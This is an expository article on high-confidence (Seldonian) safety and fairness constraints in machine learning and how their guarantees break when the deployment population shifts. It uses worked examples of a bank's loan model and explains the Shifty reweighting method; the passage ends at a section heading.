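# High-confidence safety and fairness constraints when the deployment population changes

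## What a safety test promises, and the population it assumes

High-confidence constrained learning is a branch of machine learning whose algorithms return a model only if a statistical test on held-out data shows, at a confidence level the user chooses, that the model respects a limit the user has set. A safety limit might require that an insulin-dosing program not make dangerously low blood sugar more common, and a fairness limit might require that a lender approve men and women at similar rates. Ordinary training looks for the model with the best score on the data, without such a test, so a user who wants to rule out some behaviour has to add a penalty for it and guess how large the penalty should be.

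Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues gave the approach its general form in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They called the algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same design to language models trained on human preferences. In its basic form, the guarantee applies to the population that supplied the data, which may differ from the population the model is later used on.

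### The constraint and the guarantee

Take a bank that wants a model to decide which applicants get a loan. Write $\theta$ for a model. The constraint function $g$ gives each model a number, scaled so that the model is acceptable exactly when $g(\theta) \le 0$. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, use demographic parity as their example, the requirement that positive decisions go to the same fraction of two groups, up to some tolerance $\varepsilon$. For the bank,

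$$g(\theta) = \big|\Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{man}) - \Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{woman})\big| - \varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, a model that approves 58% of men and 49% of women has $g = 0.09 - 0.15 = -0.06$, which is acceptable. These percentages describe the whole population of applicants, but the bank has only a sample of it, the data set $D$.

An algorithm $a$ takes $D$ and returns a model $a(D)$. A Seldonian algorithm satisfies

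$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta ,$$

where the user picks $\delta$, the allowed failure probability, often 0.05. The only random thing in this statement is $D$. Any particular model either violates the constraint or doesn't. Thomas and colleagues explain the guarantee by repetition: if one drew a great many data sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most about $100\delta$% of the runs would produce a violating model. So $\delta$ is neither the share of applicants whom the model treats unfairly nor the chance that the model now on the bank's servers is unfair.

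The limit $\delta$ also applies across all data sets, including those from which the algorithm returns no model. An algorithm that releases a model in one run out of ten could therefore meet $\delta = 0.05$ even if half of its released models violate the constraint.

### From data to a model, or to no model

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Split $D$ into candidate data $D_c$ and safety data $D_s$. The regression algorithms of Thomas and colleagues put 20% in the first part and 80% in the second.
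2. Use $D_c$ to choose one candidate model $\theta_c$, the one that promises the best accuracy among those likely to pass the coming test.
3. Use $D_s$ to compute a high-confidence upper bound on $g(\theta_c)$.
4. If the bound is at most zero, return $\theta_c$. Otherwise return "no solution found".

For the third step the simplest tool is Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are independent draws of a quantity whose possible values span a range of width $b$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ their true mean is no larger than

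$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The bank can pair each man in the safety data with a woman and let $Z_i$ be the decision for the man minus the decision for the woman, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The values run from −1 to 1, so $b = 2$. Because the constraint contains an absolute value, the bank bounds the gap in both directions and allots $\delta/2$ to each. Suppose the sample gap is 0.09 and $\delta = 0.05$. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is 0.086 and the bound is 0.176, so the algorithm returns "no solution found". With 4,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to 0.043 and the bound to 0.133, so the algorithm returns the model.

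The split avoids a multiple-testing problem. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) point out in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the forerunner of the general framework, that an algorithm which tests two candidates on the same data and returns whichever passes can err with probability up to $2\delta$. A real search compares far more than two candidates. If the search uses only $D_c$, the algorithm tests a single candidate on the safety data, and does so only once.

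Hoeffding's bound holds for any distribution of bounded values, but its margin is wide. Many implementations use Student's $t$-test, which gives tighter bounds but assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption like this one. Returning "no solution found" does little harm where a decision rule is already in place, because the bank keeps using that rule. Where there is no existing rule, the framework may not be usable.

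The promise held in experiments where the population did not change. Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil to train classifiers that predicted whether a student's grade point average would exceed 3.0. They tested five definitions of fairness between the sexes, with $\delta = 0.05$ and 250 trials, and measured the failure rate, the share of trials in which an algorithm returned a model that violated the fairness definition. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two fairness-aware methods without a safety test, each produced unfair behaviour under at least one definition.

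### Where the proof needs the same population

The proof starts from the fact that the candidate depends only on $D_c$, so it is a fixed model relative to the safety data. The $Z_i$ are therefore independent draws whose mean is the true gap, and by Hoeffding's inequality the true gap exceeds the bound with probability at most $\delta$. A violating model has a true gap above $\varepsilon$ and passes only if the bound is at most $\varepsilon$, so it can pass only when the bound fails. "No solution found" counts as acceptable by definition.

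The proof makes an assumption about the population when it equates the mean of the $Z_i$ with the true gap. That mean is an average over the distribution $P$ that produced the safety data, but the bank cares about the distribution $Q$ of its future applicants. Thomas and colleagues define the problem so that $P$ and $Q$ are the same. The expectation inside $g$ is over the distribution from which $D$ came, and in their general formulation the future data are independent of $D$ and identically distributed.

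Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) separate the two claims in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*. Here $g_P$ and $g_Q$ are the constraint function under each distribution. In both lines below, $D$ still comes from $P$.

$$\text{Property A:}\quad \Pr\big(g_P(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

$$\text{Property B:}\quad \Pr\big(g_Q(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The safety test delivers Property A. The bank needs Property B, and A does not imply it.

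In an invented example, 80% of the bank's past applicants live in cities and 20% in the countryside, with as many men as women in each. The model approves 60% of urban men and 55% of urban women, but 50% of rural men and only 25% of rural women. Overall, it approves 58% of men and 49% of women, so this is the acceptable model from before. Then the bank expands, and 70% of its applicants are rural. The approval rate within each of the four groups stays the same, but the model now approves 53% of men and 34% of women overall. The gap is 0.19 and $g_Q = +0.04$. With 4,000 pairs of old applicants, the safety test would release this model in about 94% of repetitions, and every release would violate the constraint among the new applicants. More data from the old population would make this worse by pushing the release probability towards one.

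*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* lists as a strength that Seldonian algorithms need no knowledge of the distribution of $D$. This is true, but it is easy to read too much into it. Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the shape of $P$, but its bound applies only under $P$.

### Five ways the bank's applicants can change

The training and deployment distributions differ either because someone applies a model to a new population or because the original population changes (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*). A guarantee depends on which part of the distribution changes and which part stays the same. Let $X$ be an applicant's features (income, debts and so on), $Y$ the label, here whether the applicant repays, $S$ the fairness attribute, here sex, and $T$ the demographic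 attribute, here city or countryside.

The bank's rural expansion is a *demographic shift*, meaning that the group shares $\Pr(T)$ change while the joint distribution of $X$, $Y$ and $S$ within each group stays the same. The second condition is the assumption of within-group invariance. Barrainkua and colleagues define demographic shift more narrowly, as a change in the shares of the sensitive attribute. Keeping $T$ separate from $S$ covers cases like the bank's, where the proportions of men and women stay the same but the constraint between them is still violated.

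In a *covariate shift*, $\Pr(X)$ changes but $\Pr(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, a recession might lower incomes across the bank's territory, while applicants with a given income and debts repay as often as before.

Under *label shift*, $\Pr(Y)$ changes, but the distribution of features among people with a given label stays the same. For example, the share of applicants who will default might double from 5% to 10%, while defaulters have the same mix of features as before.

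With *drift over time*, the distribution changes month by month, and the relation between features and labels may change with it. For example, an income that covered the repayments in January no longer does in December because rents have risen. The bank has a sequence of distributions rather than a single before and after, and must forecast the next one from the trend.

The last kind is a *shift caused by the model itself*. Applicants learn which features count and adjust them, or people the bank has refused stop applying. $Q$ then depends on $\theta$, so the bank cannot sample its future applicants before it chooses a model. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes a similar shift in electricity grids, where operators check whether losing one component would overload the rest. An automatic controller affects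 the operating conditions that a certificate is supposed to cover, so those conditions generally differ from anything in the historical data.

Barrainkua and colleagues judge that most shifts in practice combine more than one of these types. A recession could easily lower incomes, raise defaults and change who applies, all in the same quarter.

### Importance weights

If the bank knew how $Q$ differs from $P$, it could correct for the difference without collecting new data. Let $H$ be any quantity it can compute for one applicant. For a population with finitely many types $z$ of applicant,

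$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H] = \sum_z h(z)\,Q(z) = \sum_z h(z)\,\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\,P(z),$$

and in general

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{dQ}{dP}\,H\right].$$

The ratio $dQ/dP$ is the importance weight. It weights each applicant by how much more or less common their type is in the new population, so an applicant of a type twice as common counts twice. The right-hand side is an average over $P$, so the bank can estimate it from the records it already has, and a bound on it also bounds the average under $Q$. In a demographic shift, the weight is a group's new share of the population divided by its old share.

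The identity requires a support condition, which is that any type of applicant that occurs under $Q$ must also occur under $P$. If no self-employed person ever applied to the bank before, reweighting the old records cannot provide information about the self-employed. Even when the condition holds, large weights let a few records dominate the average, which reduces the effective sample size. They also loosen Hoeffding's bound, because its range $b$ grows with the largest weight.

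The bank also needs a way to obtain the weights. *Audited Selective Verification* rejects a weighted certificate for its power grids because the ratio is unknown when the controller itself causes the shift. It instead calibrates on a fresh sample from deployment conditions.

The same identity underlies off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one decision rule, or policy, would perform from records made under another. Suppose the old policy $\pi_b$ chose action $a_t$ on seeing $x_t$ at each of $L$ steps, and the user wants to judge a new policy $\pi_e$. The weight on the whole record is

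$$\prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid x_t)} .$$

The probabilities with which the environment responds to each action appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and nobody needs to know them, provided the environment is the same for both policies. The support condition applies here too. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh note that if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, the estimate of performance comes out too low. This error is on the safe side for a lower bound on performance, but in an upper bound on a harm that can only be zero or positive, it would understate the harm.

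### What δ leaves out

The failure probability $\delta$ covers only the chance of an unlucky sample, in which safety data from the right distribution happen to make a bad model look good. It does not cover data from the wrong distribution, wrong importance weights, or a within-group invariance that does not hold. The theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most $\delta$ only when its assumptions about these are true. If one is false, the true rate may be 6% or, as with the bank, 94%.

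Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh wrote in 2015 that predicting the future from past data requires the future to resemble the past, and that their guarantees are only approximate when the environment is not stationary. They suggested that in such an environment, the false assumption of normality behind a $t$-test may be minor compared with the false assumption of stationarity. Their example of a remedy from industry is to retrain an advertising policy every day. This keeps the data recent, but each run of the algorithm has a chance of up to $\delta$ of returning a model that violates the constraint, so over $k$ runs the chance of at least one such model can reach $k\delta$.

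A stricter $\delta$ doesn't help either. If the bank lowers $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001, a sample gap of 0.09 passes the test with about 4,220 pairs of past applicants instead of about 2,050. Once the bank has collected these pairs, it releases the same model, and the gap among its new, mostly rural applicants is still 0.19.

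## Which population changes break a constraint

The bank's model violated its constraint after the expansion because rural applicants, among whom the gap between men's and women's approval rates was widest, became the majority. If twice as many women as men had started to apply, in both the city and the countryside, the model would still have met the constraint, because the approval rate for each sex would have stayed the same. For a fixed model, whether a change in group shares can break a constraint follows arithmetically from what the constraint measures and whose shares change.

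### Overall rates

Take a model that makes errors on 10% of the people in group A and 30% of those in group B, and a constraint that limits the overall error rate to 0.20. Let $q$ be group B's share of the population. Under within-group invariance the two error rates stay fixed as $q$ changes, so the overall rate is

$$(1-q)\cdot 0.10 + q\cdot 0.30 = 0.10 + 0.20\,q .$$

With group B at 30% of the population, the rate is 0.16 and $g = -0.04$, so the model is acceptable. At 60%, the rate is 0.22 and $g = +0.02$, so the model violates the constraint. The rate crosses the limit of 0.20 when group B's share is $q = 0.5$.

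A change in the groups' shares of the population can break the constraint because the limit lies between the two groups' error rates. The overall rate is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the highest group rate. If the model made errors on only 18% of group B, no mixture of the groups could reach an overall rate of 0.20. A user who doesn't know the future shares could therefore limit the error rate in each group separately, but the model would then have to do better on group B than today's population requires.

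The slope of the line, 0.20, is the difference between the two groups' error rates. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove the same relation for selection rates. If a model selects a fraction $r_0$ of one group and $r_1$ of the other, and the second group's share is $q$, the overall selection rate is

$$r_0 + q\,(r_1 - r_0) .$$

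Here the size of the slope is the demographic-parity gap. In their example, the model selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, so the overall selection rate falls by 4 percentage points for every 10 points the second group gains in share. A model satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall selection rate is the same for every $q$, and Taturyan and colleagues base a training method on this equivalence. A constant rate can still be too high, since a model that selects 70% of both groups violates a limit of 0.60 in every population.

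When a rate conditions on the label, the overall rate weights each group by its share of the people with that label. Suppose that 0.10 and 0.30 are the false-positive rates for groups A and B, meaning the fractions of people with a negative label whom the model wrongly selects. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B have negative labels, then group B supplies 56% of the negatives when it is 30% of the population. The overall false-positive rate is then 0.21, which is already above the limit. It crosses the limit when group B reaches 25% of the population, half the share in the first calculation. (For true-positive rates, Taturyan and colleagues show that the overall rate is linear in the group's share among people with positive labels.)

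### Gaps between groups whose own shares change

A demographic-parity constraint compares the selection rates of two groups of $S$, regardless of each group's share of the population. If only these shares change, within-group invariance keeps both selection rates fixed, so the gap between them stays the same. In the example with rates of 80% and 40%, the gap is 0.4 whether the second group is 10% or 90% of the population.

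The argument applies to any quantity computed within each group of $S$ and then compared across groups, including error rates, false-positive rates, true-positive rates and precision (the fraction of selected people whose label is positive). So if nothing inside the groups changes, a demographic shift in the narrower sense of Barrainkua and colleagues cannot make a fixed model violate any of these constraints.

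Some fairness measures include each group's share of the population. One is statistical parity subgroup fairness, which Kearns and colleagues proposed and Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) examine in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. It multiplies the difference between a group's selection rate and the overall rate by the group's share. Suppose a model selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority whose share is $q$. The measure then equals $0.7\,q(1-q)$, which is 0.033 for a minority of 5% and 0.063 for a minority of 10%. With a limit of 0.05, the model would be acceptable only in the first population.

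Foulds and colleagues object that this weighting makes an extreme disparity look tolerable when the minority is small. They instead use the ratio of the group rates, which is 8 here whatever the minority's share of the population. But Kearns and colleagues had a statistical reason for the weight, which let them prove that estimates from a sample would be close to the true values. Without the weight, a reliable estimate for a small group requires enough data from that group.

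That problem affects the safety test too, because the invariance applies to the true gap and the test uses only a sample. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, enumerated all 553,270,671 ways in which a classifier's right and wrong predictions could be distributed across two groups totalling 56 people. When one group was very small, the gap in true-positive rates was often undefined, because the group contained nobody with a positive label. They also list demographic parity as sensitive to group proportions, by which they mean that the spread of its values over all those possible outcomes changes with the proportions. This is consistent with the calculation above, which follows a single model.

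Retraining on the new population produces a different model, so the invariance no longer applies. Brzezinski and colleagues tested this case with samples of about 1,100 people from the Adult data set, which contains US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They varied the share of women from 1% to 99% and trained six kinds of classifier, with 50 repetitions per sample. The fairness measures changed little with the share of women and much more with the share of high earners. This is only mildly reassuring, because they made half of each sex high earners when they varied the share of women. In the real data, the share of high earners may differ between the sexes, and a retrained model could learn that difference.

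### Gaps when a different attribute shifts

Now let $S$ be race and let the demographic attribute $T$ be sex. A model selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women of race a, and 50% of both sexes of race b. Race is independent of sex, so the share of men, $w$, is the same in each race. The gap between the races is

$$\big|0.6\,w + 0.4\,(1-w) - 0.5\big| = 0.2\,\big|w - 0.5\big| .$$

The gap is 0 when there are equal numbers of men and women. It rises to 0.06 when 80% are men, which violates a constraint with tolerance $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The racial shares don't appear in the formula, so this violation can occur even if they stay the same.

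The model favoured race a by 10 points among men and race b by 10 points among women, so the differences cancelled when there were equal numbers of men and women. When $S$ and $T$ are independent, the overall gap is a weighted average of the signed gaps within the groups of $T$. The bank's constraint failed in the same way. The gap between men and women was 0.05 in the city and 0.25 in the countryside, so the overall gap exceeded the limit of 0.15 once more than half the applicants were rural.

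Without independence, each group of $S$ has its own mix of $T$:

$$\Pr(\text{select}\mid S=s) = \sum_t \Pr(\text{select}\mid S=s,\,T=t)\,\Pr(T=t\mid S=s) .$$

A change in the shares of $T$ then alters the last factor by different amounts for different $s$. Foulds and colleagues give an example of university admissions with numbers adapted from a medical study of kidney stones:

| Admitted | Gender 1 | Gender 2 |
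|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Gender 1 has a higher admission rate than gender 2 within each race but a lower rate overall, because most of its applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rates. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Suppose race 1 grows from 51% to 90% of applicants, while the gender mix within each race and the four admission rates stay the same. Gender 1's overall rate rises to 88% and gender 2's to 86%. The gap changes from 4.6 points in favour of gender 2 to 1.8 points in favour of gender 1.

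The best-known real case is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in autumn 1973. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) reports that most departments nevertheless admitted women at a higher rate than men, and attributes the paradox to differences in the departments' popularity. Here $T$ is the department, and a change in where people apply would alter the university-wide gap even if every department kept its admission rates.

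For false-positive rates, the relevant mix is that of $T$ among people in group $s$ with negative labels. Race and sex may be dependent among people with negative labels even if they are independent in the whole population, so a user who has checked independence only in the whole population can't rely on the simpler formula for independent attributes.

### Choosing T, and constraining intersections

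$T$ should be the attribute whose shares the user expects to change, whether or not anyone regards it as a ground of discrimination. In the race example, the share of men changed. A user who took race as both $S$ and $T$ would conclude that no shift could break the constraint, which is correct for changes in racial shares but not for this change. If the shares of two attributes may both change, $T$ can be their combination, with a separate group for each pair of values. Finer groups also make within-group invariance more plausible, but they leave fewer people in each group for estimating a rate.

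A constraint on every intersection of $S$ and $T$ protects against any change in the intersections' shares of the population. Each race's selection rate is an average over the men and women of that race, so it lies between the lowest and highest rates of the intersections. If all four intersections' rates are within 0.05 of one another, the two races' rates are also within 0.05 of each other, whatever the share of men and whatever the dependence between race and sex. Foulds and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ratios, that a bound on the ratio of outcome probabilities between any two intersections also holds for each attribute alone and for any subset of the attributes.

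Fairness along two attributes separately doesn't imply fairness at their intersections, as *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* points out. Suppose a model selects 60% of men and 40% of women of race a, and 40% of men and 60% of women of race b. If these four groups are the same size, each race and each sex has a selection rate of 50%, and both parity constraints hold exactly. If the population changes so that each race is 80% men, the selection rates become 56% for race a and 44% for race b, which breaks parity between races.

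This protection is hard to achieve and can reduce accuracy. In the admissions table, rejection rates differ by a factor of 4.5 between the extreme intersections but only by 1.26 between the genders. A university that cared only about gender would still have to shrink the much larger disparity between intersections to get a guarantee for every racial mix. Ten two-valued attributes also produce 1,024 intersections, many of which are likely to be nearly empty in a data set of ordinary size. When Foulds and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult data to reduce intersectional disparity, accuracy fell from 0.839 to 0.811, and the rate of some outcome still differed by a factor of about 5 between the extreme intersections, compared with about 8 for an ordinary classifier.

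### Changes inside a group

All of these results assume within-group invariance. Without it, even a gap between groups of $S$ that depends on no group share can move. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study label shift inside each group, where the share of positive labels can change by a different amount in each. Let $\beta_s$ be the share of positive labels in group $s$, and let $\text{TPR}_s$ and $\text{FPR}_s$ be the model's true-positive and false-positive rates there. Then

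$$\Pr(\text{select}\mid S=s) = \text{FPR}_s + \beta_s\,(\text{TPR}_s - \text{FPR}_s) .$$

Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and a lender's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, so it approves 50% of each group. Then a factory closes, and the share who would repay falls to 30% in one group. The model now approves 38% of that group, so the demographic-parity gap, the difference in approval rates, rises from 0 to 0.12 even though each group's share of the population is unchanged. Precision in that group falls from 0.80 to 0.63. The model still satisfies equalized odds, because its true-positive and false-positive rates are still equal across the groups. Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalized odds always continues to hold under this kind of change.

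A more informative model is *more* exposed, because the gap moves in proportion to $\text{TPR}_s - \text{FPR}_s$. The signed gap stays fixed only if

$$(\text{TPR}_0-\text{FPR}_0)\,\Delta\beta_0 = (\text{TPR}_1-\text{FPR}_1)\,\Delta\beta_1 ,$$

where $\Delta\beta_s$ is the change in the share of positive labels. Asiaee and Aryan conclude that a classifier which does better than chance in both groups cannot, except by this coincidence, satisfy exact demographic parity both before and after. A constraint with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is more forgiving, since it fails only when the drift uses up the slack. They also remark that the gap is stable if the shares of positive labels change by the same proportion in every group, but this doesn't follow from their formula. With the lender's model, doubling the shares from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.8 doubles the gap from 0.12 to 0.24.

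In Asiaee and Aryan's synthetic data, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 at every shift size, while the demographic-parity gap grew from almost 0 to more than 0.2. On Adult, an unadapted model had a parity gap of 0.149 when the two groups' shares of high earners were 20% and 25%, and 0.216 when they were 8% and 45%. They created these shifts by resampling, which by construction keeps the distribution of features the same among people with a given label. The experiments therefore confirm the formulas but can't show how often real populations change this way.

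If the features change as well, equalized odds is not guaranteed either. For example, creditworthy applicants in one group might start to have shorter credit histories, and the model would then approve fewer of them. The same kind of change can break a limit on an overall rate, even if the group shares stay the same. If group B is 30% of the population, the overall error rate exceeds its limit of 0.20 once the error rate in group B exceeds 0.43.

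Data from US states suggest that real populations differ in more than their group shares. Taturyan and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to select people at the same overall rate under any racial mix, then applied it to 11 other states. Its selection rate still varied somewhat with the share of White residents, which they link to differences between the states other than racial mix.

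## Reweighting the safety test when the new group shares are known

The bank expanding into the countryside may know that 70% of its future applicants will be rural. Giguere and colleagues designed an algorithm called Shifty for users in this position. The user supplies the new group shares, and Shifty reweights the old safety data to match them before it computes the upper bound on $g$. It uses no data from the new population. The safety data must record which group of $T$ each person belongs to, but the model doesn't have to take $T$ as an input.

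Of the changes to the usual procedure, only the one to the safety test affects the guarantee, so any training method can supply the candidate model. Giguere and colleagues choose the candidate by minimising the reweighted classification error plus a penalty for models that look likely to violate the constraint after the shift. They split the data evenly between candidate selection and the safety test, and leave open the question of which split is best.

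### The weight

With $P$ again the old distribution and $Q$ the new one, a demographic shift satisfies two conditions:

$$\text{(i)}\quad \Pr\nolimits_Q(T=t) \neq \Pr\nolimits_P(T=t) \ \text{ for at least one group } t,$$

$$\text{(ii)}\quad \Pr\nolimits_Q(X=x, Y=y, S=s \mid T=t) = \Pr\nolimits_P(X=x, Y=y, S=s \mid T=t) \ \text{ for all } x, y, s, t.$$

Condition (i) only means that a shift occurs, and the proof below never uses it. Condition (ii) is within-group invariance, and the whole method depends on it.

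The simplest constraints limit the mean of some quantity $H$ among the people for whom an event $\xi$ holds:

$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[H \mid \xi] - \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit. To keep the false-positive rate for women below 20%, a user lets $H$ be 1 if the model selects the person and 0 if not, lets $\xi$ be the event that the person is a woman with a negative label, and sets $\tau = 0.2$. For a limit on the overall error rate, $H$ is 1 when the model makes an error, and $\xi$ holds for everybody.

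Shifty multiplies each person's $H$ by the weight

$$\varphi(t) = \frac{\Pr_Q(T=t \mid \xi)}{\Pr_P(T=t \mid \xi)} .$$

The numerator describes the new population, so the user can't measure it. Bayes' theorem and condition (ii) turn it into quantities that the user does have:

$$\varphi(t) = \frac{\Pr_P(\xi \mid T=t)\,\Pr_Q(T=t)}{\Pr_P(T=t \mid \xi)\,\sum_{u} \Pr_P(\xi \mid T=u)\,\Pr_Q(T=u)} .$$

The new group shares $\Pr_Q(T=t)$ are now the only input from the new population. Applying Bayes' theorem once more gives a form that is easier to interpret:

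$$\varphi(t) = \frac{\Pr_Q(T=t)}{\Pr_P(T=t)} \cdot \frac{\Pr_P(\xi)}{\Pr_Q(\xi)} .$$

The first factor is the group's new share divided by its old share. The second is the same for every group and corrects for the event $\xi$ becoming more or less common. Without conditioning, $\xi$ always holds, so the second factor is 1 and the weight equals the first factor.

A user who forgets the second factor can release a bad model. Suppose again that the false-positive rates are 0.10 in group A and 0.30 in group B, and that 20% of A and 60% of B have negative labels. If B's share of the population falls from 60% to 30%, the overall false-positive rate falls from 0.26 to 0.21, which is still above a limit of 0.20. Weighting by the share ratios alone would give an estimate of 0.15, and with enough data the test would release the model. The missing factor is $0.44/0.32 = 1.375$, because people with negative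 labels fall from 44% of the population to 32%.

The event that a constraint conditions on may also depend on the model. Precision, for example, is measured only over the people the model selects, so the weights differ from one candidate model to the next.

### Why the weighted mean is the deployment mean

The proof splits the mean in the new population by group and then rewrites it in terms of the old one:

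$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q[H \mid \xi] &= \sum_t \mathbb{E}_Q[H \mid \xi, T=t]\,\Pr\nolimits_Q(T=t \mid \xi) \\
&= \sum_t \mathbb{E}_P[H \mid \xi, T=t]\,\Pr\nolimits_Q(T=t \mid \xi) \\
&= \sum_t \mathbb{E}_P[H \mid \xi, T=t]\,\varphi(t)\,\Pr\nolimits_P(T=t \mid \xi) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi(T)\,H \mid \xi] .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the law of total expectation. The second uses condition (ii), under which the mean of $H$ within each group is the same before and after the shift. The third substitutes the definition of $\varphi$, and the fourth rewrites the sum as a single mean over the old population. A bound on the weighted mean therefore also bounds the mean at deployment, which gives Property B.

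The third line requires the support condition, that every group with a share of the new population also occurs in the old one. (The theorem as printed assumes only that $\Pr(T=t) \ge 0$, which is true of any probability, but the proof requires $\Pr(T=t) > 0$.) The safety data must also contain these groups, because without any rural records the bank's weighted mean would leave out 70% of its future applicants.

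### The bound, with numbers

Let $N$ be the number of people in the safety data for whom $\xi$ holds, and let $\hat H_i = \varphi(T_i) H_i$. Giguere and colleagues tested a version called Shifty-ttest, which computes

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat H_i + \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}\; t_{1-\delta,\,N-1} ,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the sample standard deviation of the $\hat H_i$ and $t_{1-\delta,\,N-1}$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of Student's $t$ distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. For $\delta = 0.05$ and a large sample, this quantile is about 1.65. Shifty-ttest returns the candidate if $U \le \tau$, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

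Take the model that makes errors on 10% of group A and 30% of group B, with a limit of 0.20 on the overall error rate. Group B is 30% of the old population and will be 60% of the new one. The weights are $0.4/0.7 = 0.571$ for A and $0.6/0.3 = 2$ for B, and the weighted mean is

$$0.7 \cdot 0.571 \cdot 0.10 + 0.3 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.30 = 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22 ,$$

which is the error rate in the new population. With 1,000 safety records that match these rates, the unweighted $t$-test gives a bound of $0.16 + 0.019 = 0.179$ and releases the model. The weighted bound is $0.22 + 0.030 = 0.250$, so Shifty returns "no solution found".

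The margin is wider because unequal weights waste data. The usual formula for the effective sample size of $n$ weighted records gives

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \varphi(T_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \varphi(T_i)^2} = \frac{n}{0.7 \cdot 0.571^2 + 0.3 \cdot 2^2} = 0.70\,n ,$$

so 1,000 old records are worth about 700 from the new population. The formula ignores $H$, however, and here it is too optimistic. The errors are concentrated in the group with the large weight, and a direct comparison of variances puts the value of the 1,000 records at about 510.

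Now suppose retraining lowers the error rate in group B to 22%, while the rate in group A stays at 10%. The error rate in the new population would be 17.2%, which is acceptable. Shifty-ttest needs about 890 old safety records to release this model, whereas an ordinary $t$-test on records from the new population would need about 490.

In the doctoral dissertation *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, Giguere (2021) also derives a version of the test from Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid at any sample size. In the example, the weights increase the range of $\hat H$ from 1 to 2, and the improved model would need about 7,600 safety records instead of 890.

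The $t$ bound is tighter but only approximate, so Giguere classifies this version as quasi-Seldonian. Reweighting makes the approximation worse when a rare group gets a large weight, because a few records then make up much of the sum. For very small data sets, Giguere and colleagues advise using an interval that doesn't depend on normality.

For the bank, the weights are 0.375 for urban applicants and 3.5 for rural ones. With the same 4,000 pairs of records, the model passes the ordinary test in most repetitions but would almost never pass a reweighted one. The drawback is that reweighting reduces the effective sample size to 39% of the records, even when the model is good.

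### Error inside the weights

The user supplies the new shares, but the other probabilities in $\varphi$ have to come from the training data. The proof treats $\varphi$ as a known function. Giguere requires that the conditional probabilities can be "accurately computed", and neither the proof nor the appendices of *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* widen the bound to allow for errors in these probabilities. The failure probability $\delta$ therefore doesn't account for such errors.

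For a constraint without a conditioning event, the gap in the argument is harmless in large samples. The user needs to estimate only the old group shares. If these estimates come from the safety data, the weighted mean becomes the sum of each group's observed rate times its new share. This sum varies less from sample to sample than the weighted mean with exact weights, so the bound is slightly too conservative.

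The error can matter a great deal when there is a conditioning event. Suppose group A grows from 5% to 50% of the population, 10% of each group have negative labels, and a model's false-positive rate is 0 in A and 0.30 in B. The overall false-positive rate after the shift is 0.15. This rate depends heavily on how common negative labels are in A, but 2,000 safety records from before the shift contain only about 10 people from A with a negative label. If a sample happens to contain 14, the estimated rate drops to about 0.125.

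The test can't detect this uncertainty because those people all have $H = 0$, so their weighted values are 0 whatever the weight is, and $\hat\sigma$ stays small. If the limit is just under 0.15, the test would release this violating model in about 17% of repetitions, although the user set $\delta = 0.05$. A user could restore the guarantee by also computing confidence intervals for the probabilities in $\varphi$ and giving them part of $\delta$, but the final bound would be wider.

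Most fairness constraints are exposed to this problem to some degree, because they condition at least on membership of a group of $S$.

### Constraints made of several rates

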